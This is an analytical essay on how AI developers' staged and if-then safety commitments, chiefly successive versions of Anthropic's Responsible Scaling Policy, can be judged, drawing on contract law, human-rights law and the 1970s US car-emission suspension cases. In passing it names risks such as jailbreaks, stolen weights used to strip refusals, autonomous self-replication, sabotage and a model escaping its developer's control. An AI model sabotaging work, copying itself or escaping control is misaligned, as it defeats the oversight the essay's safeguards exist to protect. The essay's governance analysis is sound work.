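# Staged and Conditional Safety Commitments by AI Developers, and How Compliance Is Judged

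## What staged and conditional safety commitments are

A staged safety commitment is a pledge by an AI developer to reach a safety standard in steps, usually with a date for each step. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a pledge to have a given safeguard in place if a model reaches a given level of ability, and to hold the model back if the safeguard isn't ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish such pledges in documents generally called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks deal with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the companies adopted them voluntarily.

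A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI model. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. For example, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and monitor accounts. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which make up the model itself. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines and cheaply train it to stop refusing.

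Developers often commit to safety standards that they can't meet yet. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it expected to need intense research and engineering to comply in time with ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". It hadn't yet written the measures for ASL-4, and it warned that they might require solving open research problems.

### What a pledge can depend on

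The simplest kind of pledge is a goal with a date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of such goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. Anthropic keeps the right to change them, though it promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out.

Other pledges depend on capability. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, also from 2023, Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. The commitment has no date because nobody knows when a model will reach the capability threshold, a described level of model ability that triggers a duty.

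A developer can also make a pledge depend on its resources. For example, a start-up might promise strong security for its model weights once it can pay for the staff. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. He had heard the worry that strong security might take a whole team of that size off its research.

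Other pledges hold only while rivals are behind, or only if rivals are equally careful. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the if-then idea in 2023 and wrote a primer on it for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, sketched an "escape clause" of this sort, which would let a developer stop adhering to its commitments if someone who doesn't adhere to them is close to building more capable models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Conditions can also combine. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and if it can put them in place at similar cost.

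Some of these conditions are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can check whether a date has arrived. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold requires tests, which the developer often runs itself. Judging whether a safeguard was affordable requires financial accounts that the public mostly can't see, and judging how close a rival has come requires guessing about its unreleased models.

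### Conduct and result

A commitment's condition leaves open exactly what the developer owes. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which is a duty to achieve an outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to make a required effort. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, a journal article defending the looser obligation of conduct, traces this distinction to the French law of obligations.

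UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, illustrates the difference between promising a result and promising effort with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000. Barring extraordinary events, it has failed no matter how hard it tried. The other promises its "best efforts" to expand sales. It has failed only if it did less than a reasonable firm of the same kind would have done in its place, for example in advertising, visiting customers and providing proper service. A highly specialised firm must do more to meet this standard than a less sophisticated one.

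Wording is the first clue to whether a party promised a result or only an effort. A builder promises a result by writing that the work "will be completed before 31 December", and an effort by undertaking "to try to complete" it. Under UNIDROIT's rules, the price and other terms also matter, as do how far the other party can influence the outcome and how risky the task is. For example, a space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time can't sensibly have guaranteed that a satellite will reach orbit, but a merchant who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June has guaranteed delivery.

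The International Court of Justice used the same distinction in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court said that a state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them all and still misses the goal. It breaches an obligation of result if the result doesn't come about. The Court added that a state with a duty to adopt policies must adopt ones that can achieve the goal, not just any policies as a formality.

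UNIDROIT's commentary treats a duty of result as the heavier burden. The Court thought that neither type is automatically heavier and that the line between them is not entirely clear. The Court seems right about the weight of the two duties, at least for safety research. A duty to use "all the means at its disposal" demands a lot of a rich company. A company that promised this and then assigned only a few people to the problem would be in breach well before any deadline.

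None of these rules directly governs a voluntary AI framework, but readers can use them to assess its wording. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2023. It committed not to deploy an ASL-3 model if expert red-teamers (testers who deliberately try to make a model do harm) found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and it contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". A company can keep the weaker commitment by running the tests and releasing the model regardless of the results.

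An if-then commitment also changes what kind of duty it is reasonable to expect. Nobody can be sure of inventing a model that resists every jailbreak, meaning a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to break its own rules, so a promise to do so by a certain date is hard to read as a guarantee. But any company can decline to release a model. It may lose a great deal of money and its competitive position, but it faces no technical risk of failure. A promise not to deploy until someone has solved the problem is therefore much easier to read as a guarantee.

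### One commitment, part by part

Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment examines a single if-then commitment, about a model that can guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. He wanted a version free of commercial and legal considerations, so he didn't copy it from any one company's policy.

The "if" is a capability, which he calls a tripwire. A model has this capability when it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he gives a rough profile of this person, who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He adds that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

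The ideal test would give such people basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and see who ended up with a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They could have a human expert stand in for the model over chat to learn which steps novices most need help with, then use the transcripts to build quicker tests. When Karnofsky wrote, though, most evaluators used simple tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

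Answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice through a weapons project, so a model that does badly on the simple tests is probably a long way from the tripwire, but one that does well might not be near it. Even a bad score can mislead, because a better prompt, further training or extra tools might bring out abilities that the testers missed. A model that has memorised similar questions can also look more capable than it is. To address some of these problems, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest that the capability is fairly near, before anyone can show that it is present.

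The "then" part of the commitment requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. It needs both because someone who steals the weights can undo the model's refusals. To test the first safeguard, a red team attacks the model, and the safeguard passes only if the team fails. Security is harder to define because a single weakness can undermine the other protections. Many companies rely on guidelines from the research organisation RAND, which rank security by the kind of attacker it should stop. According to Painter, RAND's third level should deter non-state hacking groups. Higher levels concern attacks by states, and there is some debate over whether a company can withstand a state at all.

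If the developer can't put the safeguards in place, it delays. Under Karnofsky's strict version, it can't deploy or even store the model until the safeguards exist. Since training a model without storing it is impractical, he concludes that the developer would probably have to pause further development once warning signs appear. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that set out this form of commitment, is more lenient toward a company that already has such a model. If its security were inadequate, the company would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with the same abilities until its security was good enough.

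A developer that goes ahead needs some argument that this is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Painter observed in early 2025 that the safety cases of the time were arguments from inability, which hold that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. He expected these arguments to get harder to make, which would leave developers to argue from their safeguards instead. Models already did roughly as well on METR's AI research tasks, which take human experts eight hours, as the experts did in their first two hours. Karnofsky had judged in 2024 that even the best models weren't close to his tripwire. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models by May 2025.

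### Where the form came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, formulated the idea in early 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and other advisers, and Karnofsky collaborated on it. Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. ARC Evals published its own general proposal a week later.

METR wanted an RSP to specify which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with current protections, what those protections must include, how the developer will test for the capabilities, whether it will pause if protections lag, and how others can verify all this. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous models soon would get strong protections soon, while people who thought the danger remote or imaginary would be agreeing to little more than some testing. METR didn't think voluntary policies would contain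 the risk and said it didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks within months. As Karnofsky described them in 2024, OpenAI's framework scored risk as low, medium, high or critical. It allowed deployment only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and further development only if it was high or below. Google DeepMind's framework named thresholds but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each one required, with a plan to specify them later. That leaves an outside judge with much less to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised to write similar frameworks, and by Painter's count up to 20 had signed by early 2025.

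### Planning and evasion in the same words

Conditional commitments work best when the safeguard is demanding but possible. METR recognized from the start that some safeguards might not be possible yet. Safeguards for a model that could cause human extinction or automate AI research might require major advances in basic science, and nobody could predict when those would come. METR suggested that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause in such a case. A developer can also promise to have the safeguards ready by the time they are needed, which is a much easier commitment to make.

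A promise of effort can be honest. The article on obligations of conduct in climate law argues that governments accept duties of effort because they can't foresee what a specific emissions target will cost over a decade or more, which is a better reason than reluctance to be bound. An AI company facing an unsolved research problem can give the same reason at least as fairly, but a company that simply prefers not to be bound can give it too.

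People disagreed about how firm the first RSP was. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in 2026 that one goal had been to make developers work urgently on safeguards, and that this relied on the embarrassment of falling short, not on the commitments being ironclad. A commenter on its LessWrong copy recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the RSP an explicit commitment and asked to be held to it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy that year, the blogger Zvi called for new words in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that the policy now had "public goals" that weren't commitments, alongside commitments that he didn't think were commitments either.

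Suppose two companies each publish the sentence "we will have adequate protections in place before our models require them". One has a research plan and intends to stop if the plan fails. The other wants a few more years without a constraint. On the day of publication, readers can't tell from the sentence which company is which.

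## When it is legitimate to meet a safety standard in stages

A company that keeps building more capable models while promising adequate protections later needs to explain why those protections will come soon enough. AI developers have mostly pointed to technical difficulty and to their competitors. Lawyers have faced the same question in other fields, and their answers are more useful for telling a fair delay from an unfair one.

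### The case for staging

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and a model that resists every jailbreak may be impossible for now. The same may be true of security against the most capable states. RAND's researchers concluded that companies can't currently reach RAND's highest security level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, sees no plausible way for the company to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years unless it pauses development or slows it nearly as much as a pause would.

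A public target also helps people inside a company get staff and money. Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's effort to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had to run filters in its production systems, placate customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get partners who serve its models to run the same filters. This work involved many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have reached its present level of protection without something like the RSP, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. He helped design the policy, which is a reason to discount his praise somewhat, but he also reports that it worked badly at the next level up. The goals there were so remote that staff could only try long shots or keep making ordinary improvements. He concludes that a target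 works best when it is ambitious and achievable, which is an argument for setting the next step now and the final standard later.

The other main argument is that if a careful developer stops, less careful competitors may take the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made this case to Shakeel Hashim for *The end of voluntary pauses*, an article in the newsletter Transformer about Anthropic removing its pledge to pause. Kaplan said that staying at the frontier lets Anthropic do safety research on the most capable models and gives it a platform to call for regulation. He didn't think Anthropic would have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all" if it stopped training while others went ahead.

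Karnofsky doubts that slowing AI development is the collective-action problem it appears to be, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down but each does worse by slowing down alone. The obvious remedy for such a problem is a promise to slow down if the others do. But he thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity and wouldn't be interested in a mutual promise. If he is right, a developer that waits for its competitors to agree may wait forever, and only a government could get all of them to slow down.

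### The case against

Meeting a safety standard in stages is a problem because the model has its full capabilities before all the safeguards are in place. Suppose a developer finds in January that its new model can coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. It expects to have adequate filters in June and adequate security for the weights in December. If it releases the model in January, it starts earning money immediately, while the public faces five months of inadequate filters and eleven months in which a criminal group might steal the weights. If a group steals them in March, the December upgrade won't get them back. The people exposed to these risks never agreed to the timetable, and most of them don't know it exists.

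Impossibility is a weak excuse for meeting a safety standard in stages, since the developer can always hold the model back. Hashim objected to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" commit to certain practices unilaterally, and thought "will not" more accurate. He is right about the wording, because stopping would be very expensive but not impossible. A company that uses expense as its excuse has to show that the losses from waiting, including whatever the public loses when a careful developer falls behind, are greater than the risk of going ahead.

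Hashim accepted part of the competitive argument: if a rival is going to release an equally dangerous model anyway, a second one doesn't make the world much worse. That seems true of only some risks. A terrorist who can already get instructions from one model gains little from another. But each additional company that holds dangerous weights gives thieves another target. If two companies each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10%. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control adds up in much the same way.

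Any company can also argue that it should go ahead because its rivals would. If four companies each go ahead for this reason, all four will be right about the others. Unless one of them stops, outsiders can't check whether the rest would have gone ahead anyway.

Hashim's deeper complaint was that Anthropic had abandoned a principle. As he read it, the original RSP meant that a developer would not build what it couldn't confidently make safe, and pledges of this kind were supposed to give governments the political capital to bind every company. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company would have paused for long under a voluntary policy, so admitting this loses little and gives regulators accurate information. He adds that the old pledge put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. A finding that a model had crossed the next threshold would have hurt the company badly, so it had a strong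 temptation not to reach that finding. He doesn't think the company's judgments were unreasonable.

He also concedes that the same flexibility that lets a company do the right thing lets it do nothing, so anyone judging compliance needs a further test.

### Rights that a state can't yet afford

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* is a treaty covering health care, housing, education and other things that a poor state can't provide for everyone at once. Under Article 2(1), each state undertakes to "take steps" towards these rights, "to the maximum of its available resources", with the aim of achieving them over time. Lawyers call this progressive realisation. A government could easily use it as an excuse for delaying indefinitely, and the committee that monitors the treaty has tried to prevent that.

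*CESCR General Comment No. 3*, issued by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1990, allows states to realise these rights in full over time, but not to postpone the ban on discrimination or the duty to take steps. The Committee said that other considerations do not limit the duty to take steps, and noted that in the French text states undertake "to act". The steps must come within a reasonably short time after the treaty enters into force for the state, and they must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted as clearly as possible". A state that hasn't begun can therefore be in breach almost immediately, even if the goal is distant.

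The Committee also set a minimum core of obligations, which includes essential food, basic shelter and primary health care. A state that fails to meet it can still plead poverty, but the state must demonstrate that it made every effort to use all the resources it has and gave priority to meeting the minimum core, the Committee says in a passage reproduced by the Right to Education Initiative. The state's other spending is therefore part of the evidence.

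This rule would be stricter for rich AI developers than for poor ones. The start-up of fewer than 30 people that Painter described might really be unable to staff a security team. OpenAI, which raised $110 billion in early 2026 according to Transformer, could hardly say it was unable to adopt a safeguard that money can buy, though it could still say so of one that depends on an unsolved research problem.

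The Committee did not forbid retrogression, meaning a step back from protection that people already have. It required that any deliberate step back be considered most carefully and fully justified, taking account of all the rights in the treaty and the full use of available resources. A developer that weakens a safeguard might meet a similar standard by showing what the public gets in exchange. Showing that the old safeguard was inconvenient would not be enough.

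South Africa's Constitutional Court took a somewhat different approach in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000). The country's constitution obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve the right to housing progressively. Irene Grootboom and several hundred other people had lost their shacks in an eviction and were living on a sports field. The Court declined to define a minimum core because it thought it had too little information, and instead asked whether the government's programme was reasonable. Much of the programme was reasonable, since the state had a serious long-term plan and was building houses. But the plan contained nothing for people who had nowhere to live in the meantime, and the Court held that this made it unreasonable.

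*Grootboom* is directly relevant to the January release because a developer with an excellent plan for December may still be unable to say what protects the public in March.

### A cleaner car by 1975

The Covenant leaves the pace largely to the state. For car exhaust, the US Congress instead fixed both the result and the date before the industry had the technology, an approach lawyers call technology-forcing. Congress had some reason to be impatient. In 1967 the federal health secretary had testified that emission control tended to "meander along" until regulation sped it up, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission control.

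At the end of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that 1975 cars emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standard, for one year only, if it made four findings. It had to find that the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health or welfare, and that the companies had made "all good faith efforts". It also had to find that the applicant had shown the technology wasn't available in time, and that a National Academy of Sciences study and any other information had not indicated otherwise.

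Five carmakers applied in the spring of 1972, and in May the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all. He had data from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which cars had to comply. He relied on a prediction instead:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, his staff used average factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, so they were assuming that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles and the limit is 0.41, it ends at 0.24 and passes with a factor of 0.80, but ends at 0.75 and fails with a factor of 2.5. For General Motors, the staff took cars with no catalyst and assumed that a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them.

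In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) rejected the companies' claim that technology counted as available only if it existed on the day they applied, because Congress had expected them to keep developing it. But the companies had submitted test results that showed cars failing. To override those results with a prediction, Ruckelshaus had to show that his method was reliable.

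How reliable it had to be depended on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A needless one-year suspension would do modest harm, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. Mistakenly refusing the suspension might do much more. In theory the EPA could shut down the industry, but about one American job in seven depended on cars, and Leventhal was sure that it never would. He expected the agency to relax the standard at the last moment, which would hurt whichever company had tried hardest to meet it. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. It would have tooled up for a standard that its rivals then escaped, and buyers wouldn't reward it, because the controls made cars drive worse.

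Leventhal thought a limited "safety valve" made the rule stronger, because a government can fairly insist on a drastic standard if it has provided for real hardship. He still didn't grant the suspension. Ruckelshaus hadn't yet ruled on good faith or the public interest, so the court gave him 60 days to make all the findings and suggested that he consider interim standards.

Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but not the method. He said he didn't know enough about things like deterioration factors to judge the EPA's mathematics, and he doubted judges should try. He wanted the agency to let its opponents attack its assumptions before it decided.

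Ruckelshaus granted the companies the one-year suspension, with conditions, on 11 April 1973, in a ruling that the Senate Committee on Public Works printed as *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). He set one interim standard for the country and a stricter one for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
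| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontrolled car | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal standard | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim, national | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 standard | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Most car models could meet the national standard without a catalyst. The California standard was meant to force companies to fit one to every passenger car sold there, so that each company would learn to mass-produce catalysts before it had to fit them everywhere.

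By then, Ruckelshaus didn't think the full standard was impossible. A new and more cautious analysis by his staff found that General Motors could meet it on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. The deciding factor for him was the danger of factory breakdowns if the whole industry adopted an unfamiliar part in one year. He might have discounted this warning if it had come only from the carmakers, but some catalyst manufacturers, who stood to lose money from a delay, gave it too.

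Ruckelshaus looked well beyond public statements to judge good faith. Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. He obtained its internal minutes, in which a member of its emissions committee had twice complained that the work was too scattered. Chrysler had also passed over the supplier whose catalysts it had tested most and chosen one whose catalysts of that type it had never tried in a vehicle. Price was a dominant reason for the choice, which saved about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money. He still passed it on good faith, "with serious reservations", because a finding of bad faith might have closed the company and put many innocent people out of work.

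A very severe penalty can therefore make a rule harder to enforce. Ruckelshaus was unwilling to make a finding that would have shut down a company, even though he did not work for it. Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic, where the people assessing the model worked for the company that would have had to stop.

Honda's new engine met the 1975 limits easily and without a catalyst. Ruckelshaus thought that if the American companies had begun work on such engines early in 1971, large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have complied. He attributed their failure to excessive caution and a lack of foresight, and did not accuse them of bad faith.

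Technology-forcing put catalysts on the road quickly, but the one-year extension turned into a delay of about five years. By the time of the ruling, three of the six cars in a General Motors test fleet had met the limits after 50,000 miles, and most new American cars had catalysts by the 1975 model year. Leventhal had described the 1976 deadline as absolute, but Congress and the EPA postponed it repeatedly. The original limits took effect only with the 1980 models for hydrocarbons and the 1981 models for carbon monoxide, with some waivers even then. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, recalled in 1973 that before Congress acted, the industry had agreed to reach clean-car goals by 1980.

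### Tests for an AI developer

Someone judging a staged safety commitment could take the following from these cases.

1. Ask who finds the standard impossible. A developer should show that nobody could build the safeguard in time, including people using a different design. If it could comply by delaying a release, it is pleading cost and should say so.
2. Look for work that has already begun, with people and money assigned to it. Spending relative to revenue, compared with rivals, is a fair first check. Internal records are better.
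3. There should be a floor, such as security against ordinary criminals, that applies from the first day. A developer that falls below it while spending freely on bigger models can't blame a lack of resources.
4. The plan must protect people during the interval. If the safeguard is half finished, the developer can limit the capability too, for example by giving the model only to vetted users, much as Ruckelshaus tried catalysts in one state first.
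5. The delay needs an end date and a stated consequence if the developer misses it. The consequence should be one that somebody would really impose.
6. If the developer has to lower the standard, it should do so early and publish its reasons, because a last-minute retreat penalises whoever took the standard seriously.
7. Outsiders should be able to see the assumptions behind any claim that the interim risk is low, and to challenge them before the release.

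The fourth test matters most because it answers the main objection to staging, which is that the public bears the risk until the work is done. A developer could pass all the other tests and still leave the public exposed to that risk.

### Where the comparisons break down

Congress wrote the emission standard. The carmakers couldn't change it or grant themselves a suspension, the EPA could subpoena their documents, and the Academy studied the technology independently. An AI developer with a voluntary framework writes the standard, holds the evidence and decides whether its own reasons for missing the standard are good enough. Governments have begun to take over some of these roles, and the EU has its own first-year allowance for good-faith effort, but much of what developers promise is still not subject to a regulator who can refuse a delay, as Ruckelshaus did. Leventhal's allocation of the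 burden of proof therefore doesn't carry over. He let the companies' test results stand unless the regulator could answer them, and without a regulator that rule would let the developer win by default.

The public was also safer during the delay than before it, because a 1975 car built under the suspension was about twice as clean as a 1974 car. AI models, by contrast, usually become more capable while the safeguards are catching up, so the same unfinished safeguard can leave more risk in the second year than in the first. To justify a delay by this comparison, a developer would have to hold its models' dangerous capabilities roughly constant until the safeguards were ready.

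The largest difference is in the harm. Leventhal favoured the companies because another year of somewhat dirtier exhaust would do little damage. If a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected toll is a thousand deaths, and his way of weighing mistakes would put the heavier burden on the company that wanted to release. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the 1972 hearings that the agency could relax the standard later if it wrongly refused a suspension, but probably couldn't take back a suspension it had wrongly granted. Leventhal wasn't persuaded, since a late relaxation would hurt Ford and an extra year of exhaust would barely change the air. Allen would have had the better argument if the mistake were releasing a model whose weights someone then stole.

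## How to read the conditions and exit clauses

To judge whether a developer kept a commitment, a reader needs to know who decides whether the condition holds, what the developer must then do, what releases it from that duty, and who can change the text. Developers seldom put all of this in one place. Anthropic's RSP is a good document to practise on because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes.

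### Who decides and who can amend

Nearly every condition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, depends on the company's own judgment. The heaviest duties apply when a model is "highly capable", meaning that Anthropic has concluded it crosses a certain threshold. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, the company's periodic published assessment of its models' risks. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The officer also interprets unclear parts of the policy and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it, though staff can also report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command.

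The board of directors normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. The approval of the board and the Trust matters in only one situation, involving competitors.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anyone judging a decision therefore has to use the version that applied on the day it was made, since the company's duties may have differed between March and July. A company that can amend its own policy is still bound by it until it does, and a public list of amendments at least lets readers see when the company weakens its commitments.

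### What the verbs promise

The distinction between promising a result and promising an effort often comes down to a verb. Version 3.4 contains most of the possibilities.

| Wording | What Anthropic owes | What would break the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | A result by a date | More than six months without a report |
| "will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | A result, though the specific measures may change | Weaker protection overall |
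| "will make a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard | An effort | Little or no work on it |
| "aim to minimize redactions" in public reports | An honest attempt | Cutting material freely |
| "expect to continuously meet" the standard recommended for the industry | An honest forecast | Publishing the forecast without believing it |
| "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover | Serious thought | Never discussing it |

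A promise that uses the word "will" isn't necessarily firm, because a company can promise only that it will try. The last promise in the table is almost impossible to break, since one serious meeting would satisfy it.

An "or" can also weaken a duty considerably. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It could therefore drop the safeguard, report this in its next Risk Report, and still keep the promise. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, which is a promise of effort.

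Footnotes need the same attention, because a promise can be less firm than its wording in the main text suggests. For models that can automate AI research, version 3.4 lists the company's plans in a column under the words "We will", including completing ambitious research projects on security. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents. The security projects belong to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

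### Defining the next tests in advance

Under an early version of the RSP, Anthropic had to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so its ASL-4 tests had to be ready by the time it developed an ASL-3 model. The order matters because a company that writes the test after building the model already knows which result would hurt its business.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, made the testing rules more flexible. It dropped prespecified tests and instead required Anthropic to argue that its models were far enough from each threshold. It also turned the threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint leads only to more testing and faster preparation, not to the stricter safeguards that the old threshold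 would have triggered automatically.

Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. One round of evaluations had finished three days late, according to the company's online list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). A breach that small can be detected only if the rule is exact. But an exact rule can still be a bad one, and Anthropic had found that the three-month schedule led its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

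Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, ended the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into levels, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. That is a reasonable way to keep the list up to date, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing the test after seeing the model, which was the purpose of the old commitment.

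The change was also easy to miss. The policy's changelog records that the company "decided not to maintain" the commitment, but Anthropic's web page described the same version as "minor updates" and mentioned only the new promise to reconsider thresholds. The page has marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and several of the 2026 revisions, but not for 2.1. A judge should compare the full texts of the two versions even when the developer provides a summary.

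### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 has the same opening, which reads like a guarantee.

The guarantee had an exit clause in a footnote, though, and GovAI traced how Anthropic widened it. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. In 2024, it extended the clause to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it would invest significantly in making the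 case to the US government for regulation. The clause could now apply whenever a careless competitor caught up, and no longer required something close to a war.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pledge. The company now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The two sometimes differ widely. If a model could help an expert team develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security at about RAND's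 fourth level.

GovAI points out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now begins with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. The 2024 text required it to keep the stronger safeguards unless it could show that a rival was careless, while the 2026 text doesn't require it to adopt them unless it can show that its rivals are careful or that it is clearly ahead.

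Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was having trouble ruling out, along with the duty attached to it. Under the previous text, a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but added that the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

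The company kept reporting on these risks. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, and GovAI expects the new Risk Reports to cover some of what an affirmative case would have. Anyone judging compliance should still consider the timing. A developer that removes a condition just as it becomes unsure whether it has met that condition should explain why the old duty no longer makes sense. A vague threshold is a better reason to rewrite the threshold than to drop the duty it triggered.

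### Rewording the threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic said in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement.

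The difference is large. In a numerical example, Anthropic supposes that a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress:

9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling the productivity of every researcher might fall well short of this, because doubling one input doesn't necessarily double progress.

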